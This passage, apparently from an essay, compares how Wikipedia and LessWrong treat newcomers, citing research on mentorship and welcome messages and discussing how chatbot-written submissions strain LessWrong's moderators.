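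Wikipedia has a longer record, though writers often use old evidence to describe its current state. The Wikipedian's *From the Annals of Bad Wikipedia Commentary* criticised two popular internet writers for doing this with Halfaker's study. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) has the same problem, describing the number of editors as declining since 2007 but relying on papers from 2009 and 2013. Those papers establish a long decline but don't cover the decade after them.

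Wikipedia's history shows that paid staff are not enough. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, employs people whose job includes helping newcomers. Its Growth team built a homepage for newcomers and a system that gives each of them a volunteer mentor. Researchers tested the homepage in a controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias.

The Wikimedia Foundation's staff have less control over a newcomer's experience than LessWrong's do. Volunteers write most of Wikipedia's rules and make most of the decisions to reject edits, so a newcomer who starts at a friendly homepage may still meet an unfriendly editor. At LessWrong the same small team writes the software, sets the rules and decides which first posts to accept. This is a plausible reason why paid staff achieved more there, but the sites differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

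Personal attention may also matter more than salaries. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* cites a 2010 study in which personalised welcome messages slowed the decline in newcomers' editing, while generic invitations worsened it. In a 2012 experiment, researchers randomly varied the warnings newcomers got after their edits were reverted, and the best wording depended on why they had joined.

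AI has made this kind of attention harder for moderators to give. A chatbot can produce an essay in seconds, so one newcomer can now submit as much text as many used to, and LessWrong's moderators face something like another Eternal September. The program that now rejects unlabelled AI writing saves them time, much as Wikipedia's tools did for its editors, but it could also drive away people who would have become good contributors if someone had explained the rules. LessWrong could test this by giving a random half of the people it rejects a personal explanation and seeing whether more of them return with something better than in the other half.
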